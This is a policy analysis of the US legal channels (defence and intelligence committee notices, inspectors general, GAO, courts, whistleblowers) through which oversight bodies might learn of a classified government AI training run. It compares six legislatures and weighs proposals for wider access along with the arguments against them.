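An inspector who finds a discrepancy in a compartment's chip-hours needs a legal right to examine the compartment. In the United States, that right depends on which agency is training the model, how secret the work is, and the overseer's job. Congress wrote none of the main rules with AI training in mind, so several would cover the example run only if it also counted as something else, such as a new secret weapons programme.

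| Channel | What triggers it | Who learns of the run | Would the example run qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special access notice | The Pentagon plans a new special access programme | Four defence committees, 30 days ahead | Only if the Pentagon gives it that protection |
| Covert-action notice | The President approves secret action to influence events abroad | Two intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Rarely |
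| General intelligence duty | An intelligence activity, including a significant planned one | Two intelligence committees | Probably, at the CIA or NSA |
| Military cyber notices | A sensitive cyber operation, within 48 hours; a briefing on cyber operations each quarter | Four defence committees | Not until someone uses the model |
| Inspector general | A complaint, or the inspector's own decision | The inspector, then the agency head and Congress | Yes |
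| GAO | Usually a request from Congress | GAO, then whoever asked | Yes, but with limited access |
| Court | A lawsuit or a surveillance application | A judge | Only by accident |
| Whistleblower | An employee's complaint | The inspector general, then Congress | Yes, if someone broke the law or hid the run |

### Special access programmes

Most classified work has no special access protection. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) reserves it for information that faces an exceptional threat and that ordinary classification can't protect well enough. If the Pentagon trained a model on Secret files in an accredited data centre without this protection, none of the special access rules would apply.

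If the run did have the protection, the main safeguard would be a waiting period. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, the Pentagon can't start a special access programme until 30 days after notifying the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses. The same section requires a yearly report on each programme's description, milestones and costs, and another justifying new programmes. According to a note in the Code, both yearly reports ended in December 2021, but the Pentagon's 2024 rules still direct officials to prepare reports for Congress, so some reporting probably continues.

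The Pentagon might avoid the 30-day wait by using an existing programme. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) lets officials add new secrets to an existing programme. If they added the example run to a programme on cyber tools, they could argue that they had not started a new programme.

Members of the defence committees may see any ordinary special access programme within their committee's remit. Members of the intelligence committees may see only those that the defence secretary or deputy designates as related to intelligence. Each of these six committees may have one staff member from each party with access to all the programmes in its remit, or 12 staff in total. Members' personal staff get no access, so a senator who heard about a 10²⁶ FLOP run couldn't ask a technical adviser in their own office what that meant.

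The defence secretary can "waive" normal reporting for the most secret programmes, leaving out information that would harm national security if included. The secretary must still give that information, and the reason for the waiver, to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight such members. The Pentagon also gives access to each committee's staff directors and one security manager. Other committee members could vote to fund a waived training run without knowing about it.

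Title 10's waiver doesn't mention the 30-day wait, so as the law is written, even a waived Pentagon programme should wait. But Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the administrator of NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, waive the waiting period itself and inform only the committee chairs and senior minority members.

The Pentagon's central office for special access programmes must keep records of the information about them that it gives Congress. A committee that first heard of the example run in 2031 could use those records to check whether any of its members knew about it earlier.

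### Covert action and the gap between two authorities

A covert action is a secret attempt by the government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the President must approve each one in a written finding and normally report it to the intelligence committees before it begins. The definition excludes intelligence gathering and traditional military activities. Training a model in a Virginia data centre would rarely qualify, because training does not itself influence conditions abroad. Using the finished model for secret propaganda in another country would qualify.

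One exception is that the President must also report any "significant undertaking" within an already approved covert action. To decide whether an undertaking is significant, the President must consider its cost and whether it needs wider authority for research and development. A $140 million run to build a model for an approved operation might well count.

In extraordinary circumstances the President may limit the notice to the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in both houses and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. A different group of eight hears about waived programmes. Other members of the intelligence committees get only a general description. After 180 days the President must show those members the finding or explain to the Gang of Eight why it should stay restricted. The President can also give no advance notice and inform the committees later, "in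 a timely fashion". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that these exceptions could keep much of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

The general duty to report intelligence activities is more useful for a training run. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3091* requires the President to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned activities. A large CIA or NSA run should qualify as significant, but the law sets no spending or computing threshold. This duty also doesn't give the committees power to approve or reject the run.

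Military work follows rules usually called Title 10 authority, while intelligence work comes under Title 50. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting deadlines. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 48 hours about a sensitive military operation, such as an attempt to kill or capture a particular person. It also briefs them quarterly on offensive cyber operations. The paper omits another section of Title 10, which requires written notice of any sensitive cyber operation within 48 hours.

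The NSA and the military's Cyber Command share a headquarters and have long had the same leader, so either might train a model for breaking into foreign networks. The intelligence committees should hear about the run if the NSA trained the model, but if Cyber Command did, the defence committees might hear only after someone had used it, because the 48-hour notice and the quarterly briefing both cover operations. Even if the quarterly briefing included training, the 90-day example run could end before the committees heard of it. Congress could close this gap by requiring the same notice to both sets of committees, whichever authority the agency used.

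### Inspectors, auditors, judges and whistleblowers

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that inspectors general, the watchdogs within agencies, can by law read agency records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from staff. They don't need a compute threshold or a presidential finding to begin a review, and they can be effective, as when an inspector general's report ended MKULTRA.

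But agency heads can stop some of these reviews. The defence secretary may block an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general that needs access to intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, if national security requires it. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress. The CIA's director has a similar power and must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. A committee told of a blocked audit at an AI data centre would have good reason to ask what was happening there.

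Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice, but did not reinstate anyone.

GAO can send outside auditors, but it has trouble finding undisclosed runs. The Pentagon grants GAO staff access to special access programmes only for specific projects, normally after consulting the leaders of the defence committees. A 2011 intelligence directive generally keeps GAO from reviewing core intelligence work, and GAO can't sue for records on activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence.

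Judges see even less because they have to wait for a case. A citizen would struggle to show a personal injury from a secret run, as Richardson did with the CIA's budget, and the government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some surveillance, might ask how an agency trained a model used in its request. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, expects the court to ask about training data and error rates. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, is less confident and suggests that Congress require agencies to disclose this information. The court would learn only about models used for surveillance, and only after training.

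Whistleblowers may be the best source on a run that an agency is hiding. An intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then normally has seven days to send a credible complaint to the intelligence committees. Wilfully withholding an important fact about an intelligence activity from Congress counts as an urgent concern, but a difference of opinion about policy does not. An engineer who reported that the committees had never heard of the example run would therefore have a strong case, stronger than that of an engineer who thought a properly reported run was too dangerous.

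Hastings-Woodhouse finds a related problem in a law that protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer might be unable to prove such a danger because experts disagree so much about AI risks. She points to a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Forethought proposes letting whistleblowers in national security work report to Congress.

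### The "double black box"

Even a reviewer with clearance and full access may not understand what they see. Classification hides the government's decisions from outsiders, and the workings of an AI system are obscure even to the officials who rely on it. Deeks calls this combination the double black box in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, which summarises her book of that name.

Deeks says Congress has too few staff and too little expertise to oversee national security work well. Patel adds that agency lawyers will struggle to trace a model's training data, especially when a contractor did the training. For the example run, a reviewer would have to judge whether 40% utilisation was plausible and whether the agency had tested for the right dangers. The 12 staff members with broad access to special access programmes must also cover aircraft, satellites and everything else the Pentagon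 protects this way.

Deeks proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, and a law on high-risk national security AI modelled on the covert-action rules. Patel objects that such rules assume separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system on a battlefield may run continuously. This is less of a problem for training, since a large run has a planned start, a budget and an end. An agency can therefore report it much as it would an operation.

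Congress could also give its staff better data. A law reproduced in a note to *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to give defence committee staff direct access to certain information systems, including one that tracks weapons purchases. If Congress added a system that showed each data centre's total chip-hours, staff could notice a large run without waiting for a briefing.

### Six legislatures compared

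Other democracies also have oversight bodies that read classified material. In their October 2026 study, Malik and colleagues compared six of them to find out which could receive a report on an autonomous cyber weapon within 72 hours of its authorisation. They used five criteria: a legal right to classified information, the power to compel evidence, closed sessions, the ability to publish findings, and a remit that covers AI or cyber work.

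Five of the six bodies had access to classified information and could meet in private. But Malik and colleagues found that at most one, the US intelligence committees (which they count as a single body), could lawfully receive a report on a particular operation that was under way or about to begin. In several countries, the same law that gave a body access to secrets also barred it from receiving information about current operations.

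A training run is a different kind of activity, so the table adds how each obstacle might apply to one.

| Country | Obstacle to notice of a current operation | Likely effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The committee and the Prime Minister must normally agree that the operation is over | The committee could ask about spending and policy, but ministers might call the run operational |
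| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned | The committee could review an agency's spending, unless the agency called the run an operation |
| France | The law excludes current operations and the instructions for them | A general research run might fall outside the exclusion |
| Germany | The remit covers three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units | An intelligence agency's run might qualify; a military one would not |
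| India | The defence committee has no legal right to classified briefings | The same obstacle applies |
| United States | Advance notice covers covert action but not all military cyber operations | Training is rarely covert action, so the general intelligence duty matters more |

The study is therefore probably too pessimistic about training runs in Britain and Australia, and its reason for passing the United States doesn't apply to them. A body's right to ask about spending doesn't oblige anyone to tell it that a run exists. The criteria also omit technical skill, which a committee would need to understand a training log.

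Malik and colleagues scored the laws, then had three separate copies of a language model score them without access to the paper. The copies matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53% of cases, but all three rated only the US body as clearly able to receive notice of a current operation. This is a useful check on consistency, though three copies of one model can easily share a mistake.

Malik and colleagues prefer Canada's approach. A Canadian minister can block a review of a current activity but must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity does. They would add a duty to notify the committee when officials authorise the activity. For a training run, that could be when officials approve the plan or allocate the chips. A minister could then delay the committee's review but could not hide the run's existence.

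### Proposals for wider access

Patell and Guest suggest barring waived status for programmes derived from AI, such as weapons designed with it. Their main aim is to reassure rival states, but the change would also inform more of Congress. As worded, the bar might not cover the run that produced the model, because training a general model isn't a weapons programme, but Congress could name training runs explicitly. Patell and Guest also suggest setting a fixed deadline for late covert-action notices and ending the President's power to renew restrictions every 180 days.

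Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government AI project to report on its models regularly, when a dangerous ability appears, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set factor. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more computation. When she wrote, OpenAI's factor for triggering new tests was two, Anthropic's was four and Google DeepMind's was six. If an agency's last model used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods haven't improved, a factor of two would trigger reports at 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP during the example run. A factor of four would trigger only the report at 8 × 10²⁵, and a factor of six would trigger none. Under her proposal, the reports would go to the project's leaders, board and internal auditors, so Congress would have to add itself as a recipient.

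She would also give a civilian board of technical experts the power to stop a run. The project would have to present a safety case before training began, and the board could approve it only by a supermajority. Her closest model for choosing members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. That board can inspect nuclear weapons sites, but the Energy Department may reject its advice. An AI board would need stronger powers from Congress, and members whom a president couldn't easily remove.

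Forethought favours more money for GAO, which would help with the shortage of skilled auditors. GAO would still be unable to see some runs unless Congress also widened GAO's access. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for a government AI project, like the one Congress created for reconstruction in Afghanistan. Such an office could hire specialists and would watch only one project.

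Resident examiners could watch a run continuously. Bank regulators already keep examiners inside the largest American banks. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*, giving six METR staff access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. For classified runs, the GAO could place cleared staff at any site with enough chips for a large run, where they could watch the job logs, attend approval meetings and question engineers. At an assumed $300,000 each, six examiners would cost $1.8 million a year, about 1.3% of the example run's cost.

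GAO should rotate examiners, because those who work in one place for years may start to see things as their hosts do. Anthropic's arrangement began with the company's consent. Examiners in an agency would need a legal right to stay and to report to both parties in Congress, because otherwise the agency could send them away when they found something embarrassing.

### The case against wider access

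Security officials' most obvious worry is leaks. In 2021 the Pentagon dropped a counterintelligence questionnaire for people seeking access to special access programmes, including members of Congress and some of their staff. The change worried security officials, according to The Washington Times (2021). But a few extra reviewers may add little to the risk of a leak. Suppose 500 people already know about the example run and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 39%, and adding 12 equally careful reviewers would raise it to about 40%. Politicians may be less careful than engineers, but they can review logs and approvals without a copy of the weights.

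Patell and Guest acknowledge that a new rule for AI-derived weapons might also suggest to rivals that such weapons were close, and could even provoke an attack meant to prevent them. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the rule would be only weak evidence of a decisive new weapon. Congress could weaken the signal further by applying the rule to every agency in advance, whether or not the agency planned to train a model.

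Forethought accepts that oversight may slow the government's use of AI, and takes this risk seriously because democracies also have to withstand foreign competitors. A notice needn't cause any delay if the agency sends it when it orders the chips. A board that can halt training is more expensive. If the agency had already rented 32,500 chips at $2 an hour each, a 30-day pause would waste about $47 million, a third of the run's cost. This is a good reason to require the board's approval only for the largest runs, and just a notice for the rest.

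Partisanship is harder to address. A committee chair might ignore a secret run by a president of the same party, or expose one to embarrass a president of the other. Patel also raises the possibility that both parties may be so keen to beat China that neither wants to ask questions. Giving both parties the same information helps with the first problem, and the special access rules already do this for committee leaders. But the minority can seldom issue a subpoena. Congress could let the senior minority member request a GAO review of any reported run, so that one party couldn't prevent scrutiny of it.

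None of this would help if both parties preferred not to look. Malik and colleagues hope that a dated notice would at least give a committee a limited task instead of an open-ended duty to search. They would also let the committee question technical staff in private, because several people would struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning, while a false written statement is easy to produce. They know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight.

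### Foreign inspectors

American law gives foreign governments no general right to inspect a classified training run, but the Pentagon shares special access information with allies whose forces work with its own. The defence secretary or deputy must normally approve each disclosure, and the ally must sign a security agreement and clear its own staff to a similar standard. An allied officer working on a joint programme could therefore know more about a model than most members of Congress.

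Deeks sees allies as a possible check, because the United States needs their help and they can attach conditions to it. A Forethought study of how AI could help someone seize power recommends sharing access to powerful systems, or at least the logs of their use, with several independent groups, including trusted foreign governments. An ally could use such logs to notice abuses that US officials had missed. But the ally would depend on the Pentagon for access and might keep quiet to avoid losing it.

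A rival state's inspectors would need a treaty to review a classified run. The United States lets international nuclear inspectors visit some of its civilian plants, but it excludes sites of direct national security importance. An AI treaty with the same exclusion would leave out the runs that rivals fear most. Without the exclusion, inspectors would have to check a run without reading its data or weights, using methods such as sealed records and a computer that both sides trust. A rival mainly wants to know how large the run is and whether the treaty allows it, while a legislature also needs to know who approved it, who paid for it and what the model is for.
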